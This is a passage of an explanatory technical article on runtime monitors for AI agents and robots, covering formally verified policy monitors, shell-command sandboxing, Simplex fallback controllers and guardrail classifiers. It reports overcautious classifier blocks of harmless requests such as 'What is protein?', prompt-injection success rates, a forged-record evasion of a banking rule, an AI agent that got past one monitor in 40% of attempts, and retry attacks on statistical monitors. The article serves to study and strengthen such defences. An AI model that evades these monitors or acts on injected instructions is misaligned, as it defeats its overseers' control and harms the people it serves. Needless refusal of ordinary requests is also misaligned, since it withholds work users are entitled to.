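A theorem about this procedure needs a separate specification. Sankar and colleagues take theirs from LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic, which describes what is true along a sequence of events. LeanLTL's operators look forward in time, so the researchers put the newest event first in the log. ONCE then becomes "eventually", and SINCE becomes "until".

A program for ONCE, which means "at some earlier event", reads the log from the newest entry. If the log is empty, it returns "false", which is right because nothing has happened yet. Otherwise it returns "true" if the newest entry matches or if ONCE holds for the rest of the log, which is right because those are the only ways an earlier event can have matched. By induction, the program matches the formal meaning of ONCE on logs of any length.

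The main theorem states that for every policy and every call, if LeanGuard returns "allow", the call satisfies the formal meaning of the decision formula. Lean checks the proof once, when somebody builds the policy, so handling a call requires no proving. The theorem protects the shop only if the adapter reports the database faithfully and every call goes through LeanGuard.

The proof also does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, for example by omitting a customer's payment limit from an approval. A real confirmation button is safer than a model that infers from the chat whether the customer agreed.

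### What LeanGuard prevented, and at what cost

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters on 278 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. Without the monitor, the agents executed at least 33 calls that changed something and that the policy forbids. The true number may be higher because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. With LeanGuard, the agents executed no such calls, because the monitor is designed to pass on only what its own policy allows.

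The monitor's effect on useful work is less clear. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without it and 68.9% with it. When LeanGuard also returned the failed rule and a hint to the model, the agents completed 70.9%, and the difference from the unguarded agents could be due to chance. The hints also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because the models less often repeated calls that could not succeed. Success fell most on retail tasks, from 73.9% without the monitor to 66.0% even with hints.

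Some monitors switch to another controller when they block an action, but LeanGuard leaves the model to work out what to do next. In a test on recorded denials, Lean also searched for a similar call that the policy allows. For 88 of 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, it found such a call and proved it admissible, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs would have sent a refund to the original payment method. No agent has yet received a repair while working.

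A second benchmark, DTap, tests resistance to prompt injection, instructions meant to turn the agent against its purpose. These instructions can come directly from the user or indirectly through material the agent reads.

| DTap result, all models | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that succeed | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect injections that succeed | 22.3% | 3.8% |
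| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The very poor result in the last row mostly reflects how the researchers set up the test. They let the agents read customers' own records and public data, but issued no permission to change anything and no confirmations, so the agents couldn't book a trip or place a trade even when a customer wanted one. Of the 1,918 harmless cases that the agents solved only without the monitor, 992 failed because LeanGuard denied the registration of a patient, and 810 because it denied some other change that nobody had authorised.

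In travel, finance and law, no direct injections succeeded, but the agents also completed no harmless tasks, so these results are little evidence of how well a monitor works when it lets an agent do its job. Telecom is a fairer test because its harmless tasks rarely require changes. There, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct injections from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the agents completed about 75% of harmless tasks with or without it.

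In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in the text of the reply, such as a misreported bill. The refund monitor can't stop that kind of harm either.

### Approval rules without approvals

The read-only test turned every rule of the form "this action needs approval" into a ban, because no approvals existed. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, met the same problem in recorded data. They did not run any agents. Instead they replayed recorded runs from two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, through an existing monitor called MonPoly. Their five general rules require an earlier approval for deletions, payments, messages to outsiders and similar risky actions. In their notation, the rule for deletions is:

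□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

Here □ means "at every point in the run", and ◆ has the meaning of ONCE.

The rules raised an alarm on 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%), which is far too many for a monitor that blocks actions by itself. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because much of a banking assistant's work is moving money.

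Kekatos and colleagues attribute this result to the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an explicit approval, because the user writes only one message, at the start, and has no chance to approve anything later. The rules therefore flag every risky action, which a list of keywords could do as well. However, in 52.5% of the recorded customer-service runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the user gives permission before the agent changes something. The refund agent could therefore satisfy a rule about confirmation, provided that the shop gives customers a chance to confirm and records their replies.

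More specific rules also reduce false alarms. For the banking tasks, the researchers replaced "flag every unapproved payment" with "flag payments to anyone who doesn't appear in earlier account records". The share of harmless runs that raised an alarm fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection of successful attacks fell only from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm figures come from just 25 runs, but across all recorded models the new rule removed alarms from 75 of 700 harmless runs.

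Such a rule is reliable only if the record it consults is reliable. If the monitor accepts anything formatted like an account entry, an attacker can supply a false one. In the researchers' test, this defeated the banking rule in 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They then counted a payee as known only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made. This stopped the evasion without changing the rates of detection or false alarms.

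### Following data through shell commands

LeanGuard works only when a tool's effects are known in advance. A refund tool makes a refund, but a tool that runs arbitrary commands could do anything, so LeanGuard blocked general shell commands on DTap. Coding agents do most of their work through such commands. For these agents, *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs each command first and then decides whether to keep its effects.

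Tether runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, so that changes do not touch the real files. A local proxy holds back outgoing network traffic. Tether records the command's system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or contact another computer. It uses these records to describe what the command did in terms of 11 abstract actions. Seven of them concern stored data (read, write, create, delete, copy, concatenate and download), three are sending, uploading and receiving over a network, and one is gaining higher privileges. A monitor written in Lean checks these actions against the policy. Tether then commits the changes and releases the traffic, or discards both.

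The policy uses data labels such as Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. The monitor keeps a label for each file and one for the agent, which covers everything the agent has seen so far. When the agent reads a file, the monitor raises the agent's label, if needed, to at least that of the file. When a command copies a file, the copy gets the original's label, or a higher one if the destination folder requires it.

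Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a company that keeps a sensitive list of its servers and lets an agent upload public status reports to an outside site. The agent issues three commands:

1. Upload the report. The report is Public, so the monitor allows this.
2. Copy the server list over the report. The monitor allows this too, but the report's label changes to Sensitive.
3. Upload the report. The monitor denies this.

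The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor that checks only the command must allow both or deny both. Tether can distinguish them by the label, and would still do so if the data had passed through ten intermediate files.

System calls don't show exactly where data went. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, as a precaution. A search through every file on a disk therefore counts as reading the secret ones, even if it finds nothing in them.

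The researchers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attack runs that were in scope, but also 5 of 218 harmless runs on one benchmark (2.3%) and 69 of 1,372 on the other (5.0%). A run was in scope if every action in it took place in the foreground, left a trace that Tether could capture, and had effects that Tether's 11 actions describe. This excludes background processes, database queries, and attacks whose harm depends on the meaning of what the agent writes to a file it may edit. By the researchers' count, attacks of this last kind made up 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other. The 100% block rate therefore applies only to the kind of attack Tether can represent.

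An AI model repeatedly revised the policy after trials on benchmark runs, so a new workload might well produce more false alarms. Even the average false-alarm rate of 4.7% over both benchmarks is a nuisance when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would stop 100 attacks and about 4,700 harmless runs in every 100,000 runs.

Tether translates system calls into abstract actions before the monitor checks them. The Lean proofs don't cover this translation, and any action it misses never reaches the monitor. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by fuzzing and with an AI agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the researchers had repaired the gaps it found. This is good evidence about one determined opponent, but it doesn't prove that the translation catches every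 action.

### When a more generous rule breaks something

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that giving an agent more freedom can stop it from doing something it could do before, if permissions run out with use. The paper's example is about deleting two objects, but a shop that changes its rules could easily have the same problem.

Suppose a shop's agent may send one replacement lamp and one voucher per complaint. The monitor lists these as two permissions, lamp first, and counts each call against the first permission that covers it and isn't used up. When the agent sends a voucher and then a lamp, the monitor allows both. If the shop then widens the lamp permission to "one lamp or one voucher", the same voucher call uses up the widened permission. Only the voucher permission is left, so the monitor denies the lamp. The change also unintentionally lets the agent send two vouchers.

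A cleverer way of charging permissions would not solve this in general. Suppose an agent has one permission for "a voucher or a lamp" and another for "a voucher or a cable", each good for one use. When the agent sends a voucher, the monitor has to charge one of these permissions before it is clear whether the customer will need a lamp or a cable. If it charges the lamp permission, it can't allow a lamp later, and likewise for the cable.

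Agenra, a policy language with a monitor whose core is proved in Lean, can certify that a revision still allows every sequence of calls that used to work. For a change that only raises limits, the proof uses the invariant that each permission has at least as many uses left under the new rules as under the old. Each call is counted against the first suitable permission in the list that has uses left. Suppose that permission is at position j under the old rules. Under the new rules, it is at a position k no later than j. If k = j, both counts fall by one and the invariant still holds. If k comes before j, the permission at k had no uses left under the old rules, so its new count cannot drop below its old one. The invariant therefore holds after any number of calls, and the new rules allow every call that the old ones allowed.

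Shivakumar and colleagues tested the checks on 51 revisions they had written themselves. A separate program used exhaustive search to find that 21 preserve every workflow and 30 break at least one. The checks certified all 21 and none of the 30. The researchers don't consider the 51 representative of real changes, but they also certified one change from an actual product, an app builder that raised its agent's allowance of free messages from five to ten.

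A revision can have this kind of certificate and still be unsafe. If the shop raised its limit from one refund per order to two, every old workflow would still work, but the agent could refund the same lamp twice. The guarantee also assumes that the monitor handles one call at a time and that other services respond the same way under both sets of rules. It relies on unverified Python code to translate the policies and pass on the calls.

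### Proving something about the policy

LeanGuard's theorem is about the monitor's engine and holds for every policy, including a bad one. If the shop forgot requirement 4, LeanGuard would apply the other three correctly and let the agent refund the same order as often as the customer confirmed a refund. To learn whether a particular set of rules has a property the shop cares about, someone has to state the property and prove it for those rules.

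An SMT solver can often do this automatically. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for policies in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. It is aimed at rules that AI agents write or rewrite, which may pass every existing test and still contain a hole. In one of Google's examples, the original rule allows network ports 80 and 443, but only on production systems. An agent shortens it to:

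```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

In CEL, "and" (&&) has higher precedence than "or" (||), so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier reports that the two rules are not equivalent and gives port 443 on a system outside production as a counterexample.

The verifier can also check that a policy never does something under stated assumptions. Suppose the shop wants to be generous to loyal customers and puts a new line at the top of its refund policy, where the first condition that holds decides the result:

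```
match:
  - condition: 'is_loyal && amount <= 20'
    output: 'true'
  - condition: 'is_owner && confirmed && !refunded
                && amount >= 1 && amount <= 100'
    output: 'true'
  - output: 'false'
verification:
  invariants:
    - id: no_refund_without_confirmation
      assume:
        - 'confirmed == false'
      assert:
        - 'rule.result == false'
```

The last lines assert that without a confirmation there is no refund. This is false for a loyal customer with an amount of 5 dollars and no confirmation. Adding "confirmed" to the new line would make the assertion hold, but a loyal customer could still collect a refund for somebody else's order, or a second refund for an order already refunded. The verifier checks only the properties it receives, so the shop needs an assertion for each of its rules.

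If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the verifier can't interpret, it reports "Inconclusive" instead of raising what might be a false alarm. Google says that as a result every violation the verifier reports is real. The shop must treat "Inconclusive" as unproved, not as a pass. For deeply nested data, the verifier searches only to a depth that the user sets, so a clean result presumably holds only to that depth.

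AWS offers a similar analysis for its rule language Cedar. The analysis turns a policy into a formula that describes every request the policy would allow, and a solver can then answer questions about it. In one AWS example, the solver checks whether anyone but the owner could ever view a resource. The analysis could also have caught the error in AWS's refund example if someone had asked whether the rule refuses any amount up to and including $500.

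These checks cover one request at a time. A rule such as "no order gets two refunds" concerns a whole sequence of requests, so proving that it holds takes an invariant and induction. Sistla and colleagues use this method to prove seven properties of their 24-rule benchmark policy for sequences of any length. One is that once an agent has seen sensitive data, the monitor denies every attempt to gain higher privileges. A language model proposes the proofs and Lean checks them.

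In December 2026 AWS launched a preview of Greenlight, which combines a monitor with checks on the monitor's policies. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations until a team opens them. A language model drafts rules from material such as company procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then looks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a rule change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Greenlight enforces the rules outside the software that runs the agent, so that the agent cannot alter them.

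ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports the case that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made for Greenlight. He said that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance (the exact figure is nearer 37%) of completing 1,000 steps without one. But a monitor can catch only the errors that break a rule, and blocking a wrong call doesn't produce the right one. LeanGuard's agents broke no rules on τ²-bench but still failed about three tasks in ten.

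Garman also said that with Greenlight, agents never break their specified rules. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a Czech report on the launch, his colleague Shawn Bice explains more carefully that a proof covers only the policies and the system that a customer has specified and modelled. This limit matters more when a language model drafts the policies from past behaviour. If the shop's logs show staff paying small refunds without waiting for a confirmation, the draft may well allow agents to do the same. The rules would still be consistent with one another, so the mistake would remain until somebody at the shop read the draft and objected.

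## Monitors that hand over to a verified fallback

When the refund monitor denies a call, the money stays in the shop's account. Blocking works less well for a machine in motion. Suppose a large model steers a small robot that delivers the shop's lamps. If a monitor rejects the model's next command while the robot is rolling toward a wall, the robot keeps rolling. An aircraft in flight can't even stop. The monitor therefore has to hand control to a second controller, early enough for that controller to prevent the accident.

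### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* made the general case for it. An unverified controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. At every control step, a verified decision module chooses between that controller and a simpler backup that engineers have proved safe.

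In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks in a single pass that they are in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the items, so the result is always correct even if the fast program never works.

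A steering command is harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether it is "correct". But a monitor can often predict where the command leads, and it is enough to check that the safe controller could still recover from there. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and complex and whose secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the 747 laws can handle. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the fallback is just a predefined roll and pull, according to the survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

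The proof depends on an exact definition of the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints. The recoverable set R consists of admissible states from which the safe controller keeps the system in R forever. A robot moving at full speed toward a wall 10 cm away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the robot can't stop in time.

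Let x be the current state, u the command that the unverified controller proposes, and next(x, u) the set of all states the system could reach by the next check. The switching condition is:

execute u ⇔ every state in next(x, u) belongs to R

The safe controller takes over unless the monitor predicts that the system will still be in R at the next check if the module executes u. R is defined so that the safe controller, starting from any state in R, also leaves the system in R at the next check. By induction, a system that starts in R is in R at every later check. The prediction must also rule out an accident between checks.

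The proof holds whatever the unverified controller does, provided that the decision module and the safe controller run on time at every step. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the protection is lost if an operating-system fault crashes either of them.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a more general result for monitors that can make mistakes. Their risk bound stays the same even if somebody swaps in a hostile controller halfway through, provided it cannot bypass the monitor. This requires the monitor's error rate to cover the whole set of actions it would allow, not each action separately. Suppose a statistical test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals, and a planner retries until one passes. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten unsafe proposals passes is 1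 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With fifty proposals, it is about 92%.

### When the robot has to brake

Suppose the shop's robot has a top speed v of 2 m/s and brakes at a = 1 m/s². The monitor measures the gap to the wall every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to engage. The safe controller only brakes.

From full speed, the robot needs v²/(2a) = 2 m to stop once the brakes engage. It also travels 0.2 m while they engage, so at full speed a state is recoverable if the gap is at least 2.2 m. If the monitor leaves the model in control until the next check, the robot may travel another 0.2 m first. The total reaction time t is therefore 0.2 seconds, and the monitor must brake unless the gap is at least:

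v·t + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.2 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 m

In the worst case, the monitor measures exactly 2.4 m and lets the model continue. At the next check, the gap is 2.2 m and the monitor sends the brake command. The brakes engage at 2.0 m, and the robot stops just as it reaches the wall. A real robot would need some extra margin.

| Change | Reaction | Braking | Sensor error | Brake below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
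| None | 0.4 m | 2 m | 0 | 2.4 m |
| Monitor checks every 0.4 seconds | 1.0 m | 2 m | 0 | 3.0 m |
| Measured gap up to 0.3 m too large | 0.4 m | 2 m | 0.3 m | 2.7 m |
| Both of these | 1.0 m | 2 m | 0.3 m | 3.3 m |
| Wet floor, a = 0.5 m/s² | 0.4 m | 4 m | 0 | 4.4 m |
| Top speed 1 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 0 | 0.7 m |

A cautious threshold reduces performance. With a threshold of 4.4 m, the robot could never drive at full speed toward the far wall of a 4 m room. But if the shop sets the threshold for a dry floor and the floor is wet, the robot can hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s. The theorem would still be true, but it would assume stronger braking than the robot has on a wet floor.

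### When the physical model is wrong

For a robot on a curved path, R has no such simple formula, so a computer has to find it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, did this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Their program divides the possible positions and headings into cells. For each cell, it computes bounds on every course the robot could take under the safe controller. If all these courses stay within the limit and end close to the path, the cell is recoverable. Otherwise the program splits the cell and tries again. The computation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the safe controller, but a decision at run time takes 0.03 milliseconds on average.

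The researchers then deliberately made the main controller fail, for example by reversing its steering. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, the module looked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot stayed within 1 m in all 4,000 runs. With the same one-step rule, the physical robot strayed by up to 11.4 m. The equations omit effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the real robot was often beyond recovery when the module switched. Looking ten steps ahead still led to three violations when the module could alternate between two safe controllers. The robot stayed within the limit in every setting only when the module looked 15 steps ahead, and it then strayed by at most 0.68 m.

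Jäger and colleagues found the 15-step margin by experiment, so no theorem guarantees that it is enough on another surface or with a heavier load. They suggest including slip and delays in the equations, which would make the margin part of the proof.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace advance verification of the safe controller with checks at run time, so even this fallback can be a neural network. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, although the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. The checks still rely on a physical model and have to finish in time.

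### Handing control back

The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the model. Suppose the shop's robot brakes near the wall. As it slows down, it needs less room to stop, so the switching condition may soon hold again. The model takes over and speeds up, and the monitor brakes again. The induction covers any number of switches, so the robot doesn't crash, but it lurches toward the wall and wears out its motors.

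*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) prevents this by making the safe controller keep control for a minimum time. Jäger and colleagues instead return control only once the robot is back in a small region around the path. They can also shrink this region, which makes the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it. In a simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, shrinking the region made no systematic difference, probably because the recoverable set was already much larger than the region.

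### A robot with a small verified module

In these designs the safe controller is separate from the model. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) instead splits the robot's policy, the program that turns observations into actions, into two parts. A large part, the Controller, takes in camera images and instructions in ordinary language and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small part, the Safety module, uses this list and readings from a few simple sensors to pick the action. The Safety module is a neural network with two layers of 32 units, small enough for existing tools to verify.

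Their indoor robot has 11 laser distance readings and can turn left, turn right or go forward. One of its five safety rules is:

for all readings s with s5, s6 and s7 at most 0.2 m, and every list z from the Controller: Safety module(s, z) ≠ forward

The rule covers every possible list z, so it holds no matter how wrong the large model is about the scene. The numbers need limits because the verifier has to cover their whole range.

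Before deployment, the verifier divides all possible inputs into a certified region, where the module obeys the rules, and an uncertified region. At run time, if the input is in the certified region, the robot carries out the module's action unchanged. Otherwise, a program called a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Actions replaced | Violations without → with shield | Success without → with shield |
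|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Indoor, custom Controller | 78.9% | 0.12% | 1.3% → 0% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf Controller | 91.2% | 1.13% | 2.7% → 0% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 1.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

The shield rarely acted, but its interventions still lowered the success rate in the third task by 12 percentage points. A replacement action is safe, but it may not bring the robot closer to its goal.

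Corsi and colleagues recorded no collisions in 18 runs of a physical robot with the shield. Without it, 27.8% of runs ended in a collision. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. This is encouraging, but 18 runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one for the refund monitor because the verifier works by sampling. For the simulated tasks, the target is 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region breaks a rule. That percentage is a share of the possible inputs rather than of the robot's time, so a robot could still spend much of its time in the part that breaks a rule.

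The rules also do not define a recoverable set. If all the outer laser readings on both sides are 0.2 m or less, the rules forbid turning left, turning right and moving forward, so the robot has no permitted action. A Simplex proof would have to show that the robot never reaches such a state.

### From requirements to monitors

Safety rules in industry often start as sentences in a requirements document. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe FAME, a method for turning such sentences into monitors. Engineers first rewrite a requirement in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time. For example, a demand for confidence about nearby pedestrians becomes:

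G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) → F[0, 0.1] (conf > 0.8))

In the formula, G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". Whenever the system detects a pedestrian closer than 30 m, its confidence must therefore exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A code generator turns the formula into a small program that monitors the AI component's inputs and outputs. Yang and Wang test the generated monitors by comparing their results with a separate evaluation of the formula, which does not prove the monitors correct.

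If the component breaks the rule, the monitor triggers a response chosen in advance. A car might make a controlled emergency stop, switch to a simpler backup controller, or slow down and alert the driver.

Yang and Wang tested FAME on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule required the detector's confidence to be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 m. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without an error message, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In 100 ordinary scenarios the monitor raised no false alarms, which gives 95% confidence that its true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6% per scenario. Even a 1% rate would be a problem on the road, because sudden braking on a clear motorway is dangerous.

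In both missed cases, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians, so the monitor found no violation. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". But checking this rule on the road would require a second, independent source of information about which objects are real pedestrians.

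The tests measured the monitor's alarms but not how the car responded to them. The reaction time t in the braking formula should include any time the monitor takes to detect a failure. At 15 m/s, each extra tenth of a second adds 1.5 m to the stopping distance.

### When the sensors are wrong

A decision module sees only what its sensors report. Suppose a glass door and an open passage give the shop's robot exactly the same laser readings. A monitor that lets it drive on 99% of the time in the open passage will also do so 99% of the time at the glass door. Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

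α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α bounds the probability that the monitor allows an unsafe action in the dangerous situation, and β the probability that it refuses a safe action in the harmless one. δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For the glass door, δ is 0 and β is 0.01, so α is at least 0.99. A cleverer monitor can't help, but the shop could add another kind of sensor, keep the robot away from glass doors, or allow only actions that are safe in both situations.

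Missing data needs similar care. When a laser beam on Corsi and colleagues' physical robot gives no valid reading, the software records the maximum distance, 3 m. If a shiny surface deflected the beam for long enough, it would therefore look like free space, and the verified module might drive the robot into the surface without breaking any rule. Zheng and colleagues recommend that components report "unknown" in such cases, which would let a monitor treat the missing reading as a possible obstacle.

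### When there is no safe fallback

For refunds, the shop has a good fallback, which is to leave the money where it is and pass the case to a clerk. It has no equally good fallback for the agent's written replies. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that systems built on foundation models typically have neither certified operating regions nor verified fallbacks with precise switching conditions.

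Text has no counterpart to braking distance, because nobody can calculate how many words a reply is from becoming harmful. The shop can't take back a sentence that the customer has read, but it can hold each reply until it is complete and, if something is wrong, send a fixed message instead, such as "A colleague will answer you today". This works for a broken lamp because a delay does little harm. If someone tells a health chatbot that they have taken too many pills, a fixed message promising an answer later could be the worst possible reply, and no simple verified program can take over the conversation. Even the shop needs a program to decide when to send its fixed message, and that program has to recognise a bad reply without a precise definition of one.

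## Learned classifiers used as monitors

Developers train models to detect misleading or cruel replies because no exact rule can pick them out. Such a model, called a guardrail classifier, scores how harmful a text is and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. To train one, developers label thousands of texts as harmful or harmless and adjust a network until it reproduces the labels. The network can then flag an insult whose wording appears in none of its examples, which a list of forbidden phrases can't do.

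Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with classifiers that flagged attempts to copy the model and requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that "What is protein?" was one such request. In August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*) because it had changed its view of which requests to block, not because the risk had fallen.

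The classifier, though smaller, therefore has the same specification problem as the model it monitors. Proving it correct would require a definition of harm that doesn't come from the classifier itself. Any proof has to be about a narrower property than correctness.

### A box around known harm

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, propose one such narrower claim. A classifier built on a transformer has two parts. The transformer turns a text into a long list of numbers x, its last hidden state. The classification head then computes a weighted sum of these numbers and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

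z = w_1·x_1 + … + w_d·x_d + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Bounds through a full transformer are too loose to be useful, so Kezins and colleagues verify only the head. They run known harmful texts through the transformer and draw a box around the resulting points, from the smallest to the largest value in each coordinate. The specification is:

for every point x in the box, score(x) > threshold

The score rises with z, and each coordinate contributes to z separately. The score is therefore lowest in the box when each coordinate with a positive weight is at the lower end of its range and each coordinate with a negative weight is at the upper end.

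Suppose that there are only two coordinates, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias b of −0.5, and that two harmful texts land at (0.5, 0) and (1, 1). The box runs from 0.5 to 1 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second. Its lowest z is

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.5

which gives a score of 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the box fails. Yet both harmful texts score 0.62, so the classifier catches them. The failure is at the corner (0.5, 1), where there was no text at all.

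The method is exact, and it works for large models because it takes about one multiplication per coordinate. Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew boxes from 10,000 toxic examples. They rotated the boxes to fit the points more tightly, and tried several small boxes around clusters instead of one large box. Every box specification failed for all three classifiers at every threshold tried.

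The researchers then replaced the box with a probability distribution made up of bell-shaped clouds fitted to the same points. The head turns each cloud into a bell curve of z values, so one can calculate what share of the cloud scores above the threshold. If a cloud's z values had a mean and standard deviation of 1, for example, about 84% of the cloud would score above 0.5. The table lists these results alongside the classifiers' performance on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test texts.

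| Classifier | Threshold | Cloud above threshold | Toxic texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100 | 3 |

The lower thresholds for BERT and GPT-2 catch every toxic test text. BERT's coverage rises to 100%, but the classifier then flags more than half of the harmless texts. The 100% is rounded, since a bell curve extends without limit and one of the 10,000 toxic examples scored only 0.07. The percentages also don't describe real texts very well. Llama caught all 100 toxic test texts, although only 80% of its cloud lies above the threshold.

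### What a box can show

A failed box contains a point that the classifier would let through, but that point may not correspond to any text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap and note that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in such a region come from valid sentences. Kezins and colleagues can't translate their failing points back into words.

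Each classifier missed at least one of the 10,000 toxic examples. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds. A single box around all the examples has to fail if the classifier misses even one of them, so the failure of these boxes adds little to what a developer could learn by running the classifier on the examples. The box test would be more informative for a classifier that caught every example.

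A certificate would apply only to texts inside the box, and the single box for Llama contained just 23% of toxic texts that had not been used to draw it. Harms missing from the examples, such as privacy violations, get no box. A bigger box would contain more texts but would also be more likely to have a failing corner.

A certified region may contain texts that should be classified differently. Casadio and colleagues discuss a classifier that should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. A language model asked to rephrase such a question produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which asks something else. If both sentences fell into one certified region, the certificate would guarantee that the classifier gets the second one wrong.

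### A statistical limit on false alarms

A proof about a set of inputs covers every input in the set, including any that an attacker picks. A statistical guarantee only bounds the error rate on inputs that resemble a sample, but it requires no formal description of harm, just a sample that people have labelled.

The CRC (conformal risk control) Monitor offers a guarantee of this kind. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues presented it in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. While a model writes, a second model, the verifier, repeatedly estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as this estimate drops below a threshold λ, so a higher threshold causes more alarms.

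To choose λ, the developer takes n safe outputs and counts how many would set off a false alarm. If this number is k, the monitor uses the largest λ for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. The added ones correct for the fact that a threshold tends to look slightly better on the sample used to choose it.

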